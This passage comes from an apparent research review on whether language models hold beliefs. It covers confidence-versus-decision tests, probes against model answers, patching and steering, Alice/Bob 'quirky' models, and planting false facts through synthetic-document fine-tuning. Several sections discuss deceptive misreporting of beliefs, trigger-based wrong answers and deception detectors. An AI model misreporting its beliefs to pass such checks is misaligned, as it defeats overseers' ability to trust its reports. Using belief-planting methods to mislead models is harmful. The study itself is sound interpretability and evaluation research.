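Average consistency also varied with how confidence was measured. It was 0.61 for confidence based on repeated sampling, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. These averages partly compare different tasks, because Pal and colleagues used sampling only in the test where they challenged the answers, and stated confidence only in the other two. They think it plausible both that the methods miss the confidence a model acts on (the weak-method reading) and that some models have no fixed confidence to find (the no-belief reading).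 The experiments do not distinguish between these readings.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models gave useful estimates of their confidence yet kept answering when mistakes carried heavy penalties. This could be due to a strong habit of answering rather than the lack of a belief.

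### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

Whether a choice contradicts a belief depends on what the model is trying to achieve. A doctor who thinks a disease is unlikely may still order a test because missing the disease would be terrible. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore derive two tests that work whatever value the model places on each outcome.

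The first test is whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in half of them, and the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest. Its decisions then used information that was missing from the stated probability. The second test is whether the model chooses actions that suit a sick patient more often as the stated probability rises.

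Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each task they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. In one conversation the models gave a probability, and in another they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision and calculated how much the squared error fell.

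| Model | Reduction in error, heart disease | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 15.2% |

They describe the failures as small for the strongest models. That description is fair for the averages but not for the heart disease results, where DeepSeek-R1's stated probabilities left out more than Llama's did.

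The models did better on the second test. Their choices clearly shifted in the expected direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one, Llama on fever. The other six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition. Passing both tests would still not prove that a model holds the belief it reports because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

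Failing the first test does not rule out a single underlying belief either. Suppose a model estimates a disease's probability at 28% for one patient and 32% for another, reports both as 30%, and diagnoses the disease above 30%. It then diagnoses only the second patient, even though rounding made the two reports identical. Random variation between conversations has a similar effect. This suggests treating the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief and combining it with others.

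### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took this approach. They supposed that a model has one hidden degree of belief, z, about each case, and tested whether this number could predict its answers to 16 different prompts. They used nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: does a patient with a given age, weight and medical history have chronic kidney disease?
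- Werewolf, a game of hidden roles: is a particular player a werewolf, given the transcript so far?
- Social science: will the average outcome of a survey experiment be higher under condition A than under condition B?

Three of the prompts were questions about how likely the event was. The answer had to be a number in one, one of five ranges in another, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in the third. A fourth prompt required a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented a decision in three ways, each with four thresholds. The table shows the versions with a threshold of 33.3%.

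| Framing | Instruction for kidney disease |
|---|---|
| Probability | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. |
| Costs | Missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient. |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not. |

If r is the ratio of costs or the possible gain, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

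Smolin and Wilder linked z to each yes-or-no choice by the equation

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

Because β is always positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. A large β means the choice switches abruptly at some value of z, and a small β means it changes gradually. The model is equally likely to choose "yes" or "no" when logit(z) = −α/β, and this value of z is its actual threshold for the prompt. The stated probability varies randomly around z, which puts z on the scale of a probability.

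This gives another interpretation of the refused bet. Suppose that z is 0.6 and β is 4. If the model's actual threshold is 33%, as the odds imply, it accepts the bet about 99% of the time. If its threshold is 70%, it accepts 15% of the time, rising to 90% when z is 0.8. A model with the 70% threshold does not follow the odds, but its choices still depend systematically on a degree of belief.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the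 variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

### Why a good fit is not trivial

With no limits on how z affects the answers, one number could encode any behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations, and a researcher could assign a different value of z to each. Requiring β to be positive prevents this. If each decision switched exactly once, at a fixed threshold, the model could produce at most 14 of these combinations as z rose from 0 to 1. The equation allows random departures from these patterns, but frequent ones would make its predictions poor. Smolin and Wilder also estimated z for each case without using the answers they were predicting.

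They then made the test harder by predicting answers in a framing that was missing from the data used to fit the parameters. For example, they fitted the equation to decisions based on probabilities and costs, and used it to predict bets. They also predicted decisions in a domain left out of the fitting, and answers where both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, AUROC was close to 1 in these tests, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models became much harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers, or more flexible links between z and the answers, did not noticeably improve the original predictions for any model.

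Twelve of the 16 prompts ask in effect whether a probability is above a certain level, so the prompts are less varied than they may seem. Every prompt also told the model to reason first. A capable model could therefore estimate the probability again each time and compare it with the threshold, and its answers would fit a single number as long as the estimates were similar. On the interpretationist view that a system has the beliefs that best predict its actions, this fit would be enough for the model to have a belief. But it does not show that the model had a stored estimate before it began to reason.

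The three domains also cover only yes-or-no unknowns and single decisions, mostly with the relevant evidence in the prompt. The results therefore don't establish whether a model has a settled view about a fact it learned in training, such as the location of Paris. Smolin and Wilder make no claim about activations. A linear probe might fail to find z even when concordance is high, and that failure would not make the behaviour less predictable.

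### Framing effects and a single stated probability

If a model follows its instructions exactly, its thresholds should match the ones in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, ahead of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent prompts. In particular, they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet. This could be an error or a reasonable dislike of risk. Either way, a model may refuse a good bet because of how it responds to betting, even if its belief is the same as in the other framings. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even less capable models have something like degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities.

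This may explain some of the contradictions that Pal and colleagues found, because their betting test used the measured probability directly to calculate the best bet. It can't explain the weak correlations in their other two tests, which allowed each model its own threshold. Their models were also older, and some of their prompts required only "T" or "F" as an answer.

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a researcher loses by asking for one probability instead of using all the other answers. They subtracted 0.5, the score for guessing, from both concordances and calculated what share of the result for all the other answers the stated probability achieved alone. If all the other answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, for example, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. It was over 90% for the best models and significantly lower for weak ones. When they combined all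 the answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the true outcome beyond what z already contained, with an excess below 5% on their relative measure. We would expect this if noise in the stated probabilities caused many of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, although the two studies used different measures and mostly different models.

A stated number could predict a model's choices without being an estimate of probability. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered a question, reported their confidence and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their reported confidence was more closely related to whether they committed than to whether they were right. This is a reason for caution, but those reports concerned answers the models had just given. Smolin and Wilder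 asked about outside events, such as a patient's illness, on which the models had given no earlier answer.

### Whether the belief belongs to the model or the conversation

A model's degree of belief about a case might be the same in every conversation or differ from one conversation to another. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

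Answers that followed the same reasoning tended to be similar. In a typical domain, the choice of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case, and the other half was among answers that shared the same reasoning. These shares do not measure how far apart the answers were. For example, if all 25 answers lay between 28% and 32%, half of the variation would matter little.

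In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. They could usually still predict a model's answers to some extent from its answers after different reasoning about the same case, so part of the belief seems not to depend on the particular reasoning. Predictions generally improved, sometimes substantially, when the answers followed the same reasoning.

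The relative-belief reading predicts greater agreement within a conversation than between conversations. But the evidence about the patient or the player was the same every time, so the differences between conversations are also a form of instability. They would count as updating only if a model's reasoning raised considerations it had not yet taken into account, as can happen when a person thinks a problem through. The later prompts also included the reasoning. If the model had written there that the disease was "quite likely", it could have based all its later answers on that phrase.

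## Comparisons of what probes read with what models say

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers alone. Researchers who also have the model's activations can compare a probe's output with the model's answer to the same question. Sometimes the probe favours the right answer while the model gives a wrong one, which suggests that the model's belief is correct even though its answer is not. But most probes learn from labels, so they may extract information that the model never uses.

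### Disagreements that need not be lies

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the outputs of linear probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, on questions with two possible answers. One example is the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, while the probe gives "yes" a 10% chance of being correct.

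They sorted such cases by the probability the model and the probe each gave the right answer, with cutoffs at one third and two thirds.

| | Model confidently wrong | Model unsure | Model confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe confidently right | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| Probe unsure | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| Probe confidently wrong | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

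"Heterogeneity" means that the probe and the model do well on different questions. The word "deception" comes from earlier work, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the models intended to deceive anyone.

Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model had low confidence. On BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) and SciQ (science exam questions), confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probes also made many confident errors on it.

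| Accuracy | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL on BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-J on BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| GPT2-XL on SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-J on SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT2-XL on CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J on CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The models' answers on CREAK were close to chance, which suggests a problem with the prompt. If a model confidently answered "true" to everything, each false assertion that the probe confidently rejected would count as "deception". Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and think a better one would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

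The probes were also better calibrated than the answers, and this alone can make a probe more accurate. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions with 95% confidence, and "yes" is right for 45 of them. A probe that cannot tell the questions apart, but has learned how often "yes" is right, assigns "yes" a probability of 45% every time. It therefore answers "no" to all 100 and gets 55 right, ten more than the model. Because the probe does not distinguish true answers from false ones, its higher accuracy is not evidence that the model contained correct information missing from its answers.

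The probe also has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points better on BoolQ.

Finally, they took a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's. This average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, including GPT-J on SciQ, where accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The model's answers therefore contained information that the probe did not capture, so when the two disagree, the probe does not necessarily reveal the model's real view.

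### Right answers that the model seldom gives

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found larger gaps with newer models. They let four models, versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes read the activations over the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, they reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.75 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities.

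In one study, researchers compared a probe with the model's behaviour by sampling 30 answers to each question and choosing the one the probe scored highest. This barely improved accuracy on questions the model already mostly got right. But it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. One of these groups contained questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one at least once.

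Part of these gains comes from how the groups were defined. If a model gives the right answer to a question in six of 30 samples and the same wrong answer in most of the others, choosing the most common answer always fails, but choosing a sample at random succeeds 20% of the time. A probe's success therefore shows that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones only if the probe beats random choice, which Orgad and colleagues included as a baseline.

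The probe could also assess an answer only after the model had produced it. A model may be able to recognize an answer that it could not recall when it replied, much as a person can recognize a name they could not recall. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later formally defined such "hidden knowledge" and studied its extent, as Orgad and colleagues note in a revised version of their paper.

It is unclear how much of this signal concerns truth in general. Orgad and colleagues took probes trained on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely did better on a new dataset than the model's output probabilities, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. So the probes may detect that the model has successfully retrieved a fact, rather than that it believes the answer is true.

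They also trained probes to recognize questions on which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for recognizing questions to which it gave many different answers. If a model repeats a mistake because it has a settled false belief, its activations might well look like those for a correct answer. The answer would then match the model's belief, and a probe that predicted the truth would be wrong about what the model believes.

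### Negated statements before and after post-training

A disagreement may also arise because the model answers the question badly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how this changes with post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant through example dialogues and feedback. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. For each statement he measured how strongly the model favoured "True" over "False", and calculated

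d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and a negative value means a reversed ordering. With 748 pairs of statements, the maximum is 4.54.

The table shows the results for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China".

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
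|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their results are less certain. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models almost always favoured "False". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), whose account Laubrock discusses, attribute gaps between probes and answers to a badly placed threshold. That could explain this preference for "False", but it cannot explain why Apertus favoured "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones, because moving a threshold does not change how the statements rank.

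Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements but did not use it in their answers. However, he trained these probes only on negated statements, so, like Haller and colleagues' probes, they could learn their own rule, such as detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the result. The probes would then learn the reversal from the training labels, and the model need not have combined the negation with the fact.

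Another of his results supports this explanation. In both base models, probes trained on plain statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example dialogues, d′ on the same test was +0.69 and +3.05. Post-training may therefore have taught these models both to use the truth of negated statements and to represent it more like the truth of plain ones. Training one linear probe on plain and negated statements together would show whether the base models already represented the combination.

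### Information that the answers ignore

Laubrock's main experiments concern whether a human or an AI wrote a text, a judgment for which the evidence is certainly in the text. He used German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, and asked the models to answer "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the articles and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' answers were often near chance or below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the articles, so it favoured "AI" more strongly for the human texts than for the AI texts.

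A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs, without a language model, reached 1.73 on the chats and was almost perfect on the other texts. Such a classifier has no beliefs about who wrote a text. The language model's activations contain much of the same information about vocabulary and style. A probe can learn from labels which words and styles suggest an AI author, so its success does not show that the model had a belief about the author.

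When the prompt stayed the same, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), with decreases in 14 of 18 comparisons. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average decrease was 0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only eight of the 18 comparisons. Post-training therefore reduced the use of this information on average, but improved the answers about negated statements.

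Laubrock tested whether training could determine how the model uses such information by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text.

| d′ of the answers | Conversations only | With correct authorship labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
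| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on labels made the model's answers much better on formal texts but worse than chance on chats, where some of the signs of AI writing instead suggest a human author. Yet a probe trained on the chats had a d′ of about 1.3. The fine-tuned model's answers on the chats also correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained on the base model's activations on news. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use features that it already represented but had not used for this question. A probe trained on labels may likewise show what a model could learn to report rather than what it already believes.

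### Replacing and shifting activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations. In activation patching, they run two models on the same prompt, copy activations from one into the other at one layer and at chosen tokens, and let the second model finish its computation. If its answer changes to match the first model's, the copied activations contain something that causes the models to answer differently.

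Laubrock copied activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions. On 300 pairs of negated statements, the Apertus base model had a d′ of −0.87. Replacing its layer 16 activations with the fine-tuned model's, only for the tokens after the statement, raised d′ to 4.15, the maximum for that number of pairs. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the fine-tuned model's d′ from 4.15 to −1.09.

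These effects are very large, but patching copies all the information in the activations at those tokens, so it does not isolate a representation of truth. By layer 16, the activations at the tokens after the statement may already partly encode the answer. The results for earlier layers are more informative. In OLMo 2, patching the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations over the statement itself into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could therefore use a well-represented negated statement, but did not normally receive one. In Apertus, the activations over the statement accounted for at most 23% of the improvement, which therefore arose mostly in the tokens that followed.

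Steering, the kind of test that Marks and Tegmark ran, shifts a model's activations along a single direction. Laubrock compared the truth direction with 100 control directions, since a shift in almost any direction can change an answer somewhat. In the fine-tuned models, shifting the activations towards truth multiplied the odds of "True" by about 2.9 for OLMo 2 and 1.4 for Apertus, more than the control shifts did. In the base models, the effect was no larger than that of the controls, so this test gives no evidence that the base models used the truth direction.

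He did not treat this as independent evidence, because he steered at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At that token in the fine-tuned models, the direction separating true from false statements was almost the same as the direction separating "True" answers from "False" ones, so steering along it may just make the word "True" more likely.

Other steering effects vary widely in size. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction for correctness changed the error rate by 10.9 percentage points. Steering along the general truth direction of Ying and colleagues slightly lowered the odds of a correct answer. Yu and colleagues searched for directions that reverse verdicts, and reversed nearly all verdicts in larger models. We can't rank the directions by these figures, because the studies used different tasks, layers and steering strengths. Laubrock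 also warns that an intervention can change the output through a different pathway from the one the researcher intended to test. A large effect shows that steering along a direction can change the model's output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering.

Evidence that a model uses a probed direction is stronger when the direction affects more than the choice between two words. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when models retract a wrong answer they just gave. Steering a model towards the belief that its answer was correct suppressed retraction, and steering it towards the belief that the answer was incorrect strongly promoted retraction. Steering towards "incorrect" also made the model more likely to produce further information for checking the answer, such as a person's birthplace. People who doubt an answer often check it too, so this effect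 is closer to the role of a belief than a change from "True" to "False" is. The probe's readings matched whether the model retracted its answer even where they did not match the truth, as we would want from a measure of the model's own view.

As evidence of use, Mendozza and Søgaard showed that steering models along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. They applied the four standards to both whole layers and single attention heads, and the results were particularly encouraging for the heads. This may be because a layer's activations combine the outputs of many heads, so a probe trained on a layer is more likely to pick up unrelated information. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

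Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a representation to play a role appropriate to belief, so replacing false beliefs with true ones should generally make the model better at its tasks. A direction that only makes the model agree with any claim in its input would reliably change the model's behaviour but fail this standard.

Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, using calibrated probes and applying probes to other datasets. Without calibration, scores for a claim and its negation may fail to sum to 1 merely because they are on the wrong scale. However, calibration corrects only the scale, so a probe that ranks false negated statements above true ones will still give incoherent outputs, whether the fault lies in the model or in the direction the probe has learned.

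## Models trained to hold known beliefs

When a probe of an ordinary model gives an odd reading, researchers have no independent record of the model's belief to check it against. They can instead train a model to hold a particular belief and then probe for it. If the training has worked and the probe finds nothing, the probe is at fault. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) takes this approach to test a method that translates activations into words. The researchers trained models on biographies of invented people and interviews with them. In one test the method scored zero on facts about these people, although the researchers had confirmed with probes that the model encoded some of those facts.

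### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of binary questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training examples gave the correct answer if the prompt mentioned Alice and a systematically wrong one if it mentioned Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The trained model should say "True" to "37 + 15 = 52" for Alice and to "37 + 15 = 62" for Bob.

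They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only, where the correct answer is also the one the model gives. A probe could learn to detect either, as in Jayabahu's later game with allies and rivals, and only Bob's prompts show which it has learned. To score the probes there, they calculated

recovery = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Every AUROC is measured against the correct answers. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor (0.53) to the ceiling (0.87).

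| Recovery | All questions | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted probe on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Fitted probe on single prompts | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of averages on single prompts | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

These results come from the earliest layer where the probes worked nearly as well on the training questions as they did at the best layer. This was usually a middle layer. In later layers, the probes sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the correct answer. The activations there still contained the correct answer, since a probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.86 on his hard questions at the final layer, almost the same as for Alice. The failures in late layers are therefore failures of the probes, as in Jayabahu's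 game.

Another method, CCS, did poorly when the prompts were reworded. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten, CCS's recovery on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to −1%, while the best supervised probe's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%. The models' own answers did not get significantly worse. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52%. When CCS was trained on all the questions, including Bob's, which is how its developers meant it to be used, its recovery on Bob's hard questions was only 15%.

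Before their experiments, Mallen and colleagues had considered that a model might represent each character's knowledge only in that character's prompts, as one version of the relative-belief reading would predict. The results count against this for the quirky models. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also carried over to Alice's prompts, where they still tended to find Bob's answers rather than the model's output. Both sets of answers seem to be readable in both contexts. This may be because many of Bob's rules depend on simple properties of the question. For example, he takes a city to be a regional capital if it is the largest in its region, and a model may well represent a city's size whoever is asking. The labels used to train a probe determine which set of answers it finds, so its success does not show which set the model believes.

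The wording of the questions in four of the 12 sets adds to the doubt. They have the form "Does Bob think that Jacksonville is the capital of Florida, United States?" Given what the model has learned about Bob, "Yes" is the right answer, so the model is not saying anything it believes is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises a related possibility about any model trained to answer wrongly in response to a trigger. The model may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

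Later work has extended the design. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiments on recurrent networks, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaced the outside probe with a second personality, trained into the model to reveal the model's knowledge.

### Three ways to plant a false fact

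Bob's errors are a habit of answering, which a model can acquire without changing its mind about anything. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change what a model takes to be true. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

- Prompting: they wrote 20 sets of persuasive instructions to place before the conversation, and used the most effective.
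- Editing: they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that directly alters the weights linking a subject to a fact.
- Synthetic documents: they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the false fact for granted. They mixed these with as many ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models applied this fact beyond direct questions, Slocum and colleagues asked them for smart oven code, safety advice for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Models given the false fact in a prompt and models trained on documents mostly reasoned from it. Edited models often applied one of its consequences and missed the rest.

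Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling each one that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Making Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering did not consistently weaken its planted beliefs.

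Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on ordinary questions and counted a claim as successfully planted when the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Prompting and document training both succeeded for most facts. The probe therefore gave much the same reading for a claim that the model would drop under pressure as for one that it would defend. It may detect what the model assumes for the length of a conversation, which would also explain the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw.

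### Which false facts fail to take

Slocum and colleagues used a stricter test to look for differences between planted facts and genuine knowledge. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 unplanted facts to the test. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. Because the probe was trained on other planted falsehoods, it could learn what they have in common, and it detected most of them. The table shows the results for facts planted with documents.

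| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

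A probe might detect a planted false fact even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found that some of the features the probe relied on responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have been responding to their style. The planted true facts partly controlled for this, because they also came from synthetic documents but the probe had to classify them as true.

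Training on the obvious errors also failed to produce consistent behaviour. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This contradiction is in the model's behaviour, so a better probe would not remove it. It is some of the clearest evidence that there can be no single answer to whether a model believes a claim, though in this case the model had been trained on new documents that contradicted almost everything it had read about gravity.

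How plausible the model found a claim before training predicted fairly well whether training would make the model believe it. Slocum and colleagues measured this plausibility by the probability the model assigned, before training, to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained around 60% of the variation in most of their measures of belief. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

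Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document explaining that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the obviously false claims. They did prevent beliefs from forming when they trained the model on chats in which the instructions called the claims false and told it to pretend otherwise. Once the instructions were gone, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that this training changed a role the model plays but not its ordinary views. This is evidence for the relative-belief reading, since whether the model came to believe similar false claims depended on whether it learned them as a pretence.

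### Beliefs that the training text only implies

Synthetic documents state the planted fact repeatedly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to plant beliefs that the training text hardly ever states. They drew on Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events, explain them and cope with them. For each of six such beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable and their opposites), they trained models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with that belief.

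Their test described new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief, and counted the reply with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's choice. The questions covered things missing from the training, such as what the person would do next or why the event had happened. In all ten models tested, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the trained belief's share of the choices rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an average of 17%. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies does not explain all of the increase, because models chose the trained belief 46 to 52% of the time among the three replies that matched its tone, compared with 33% expected by chance. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised the choice of "worthless" more than the choice of "unlovable" itself.

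Wu and colleagues also predicted effects on unrelated tasks and tested these predictions in five sets of trained models: three random seeds of Llama-3.1-8B, and one each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Two predictions held in all five sets. Models trained on "worthless" stated a need of their own less often than those trained on "worthy", by 7 to 15 percentage points. Models trained on "incapable" answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than those trained on "capable", by 7 to 16 points. In Gemma, the other two pairs of beliefs also raised "I don't know" answers, by 6 and 7 points, compared with 12 for the "incapable" and "capable" pair.

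Other effects were weaker or absent. The "unlovable" belief had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and conformity did not change. Confidence and trust changed whichever negative belief the model held. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often.

When "I don't know" was not an option, the "incapable" and "capable" models got about equally many questions right. When it was offered, the "incapable" models chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both could answer. An auditor who took this reply to mean that the model had no belief would have been wrong about those questions.

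The planted state was easy to locate in the models' activations. Training from different random seeds changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98. This is much closer agreement than CCS achieves across seeds, but these runs started from the same model and used the same text, and part of the shared change could come from learning to write short, personal replies. Adding such a direction to a model without this training reproduced, at best, 30–60% of the shift in choices.

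One of Wu and colleagues' own checks weakens the case that they trained a belief about the self into the model. To remove any general preference for certain replies, they subtracted each reply's probability after a neutral opening. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from over 20 points to 6.1, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of what the main test measured may therefore be a general preference for certain kinds of sentence. The effects on factual questions are harder to explain by such a preference. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory says a belief should.

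### How well the experimenter knows what is there

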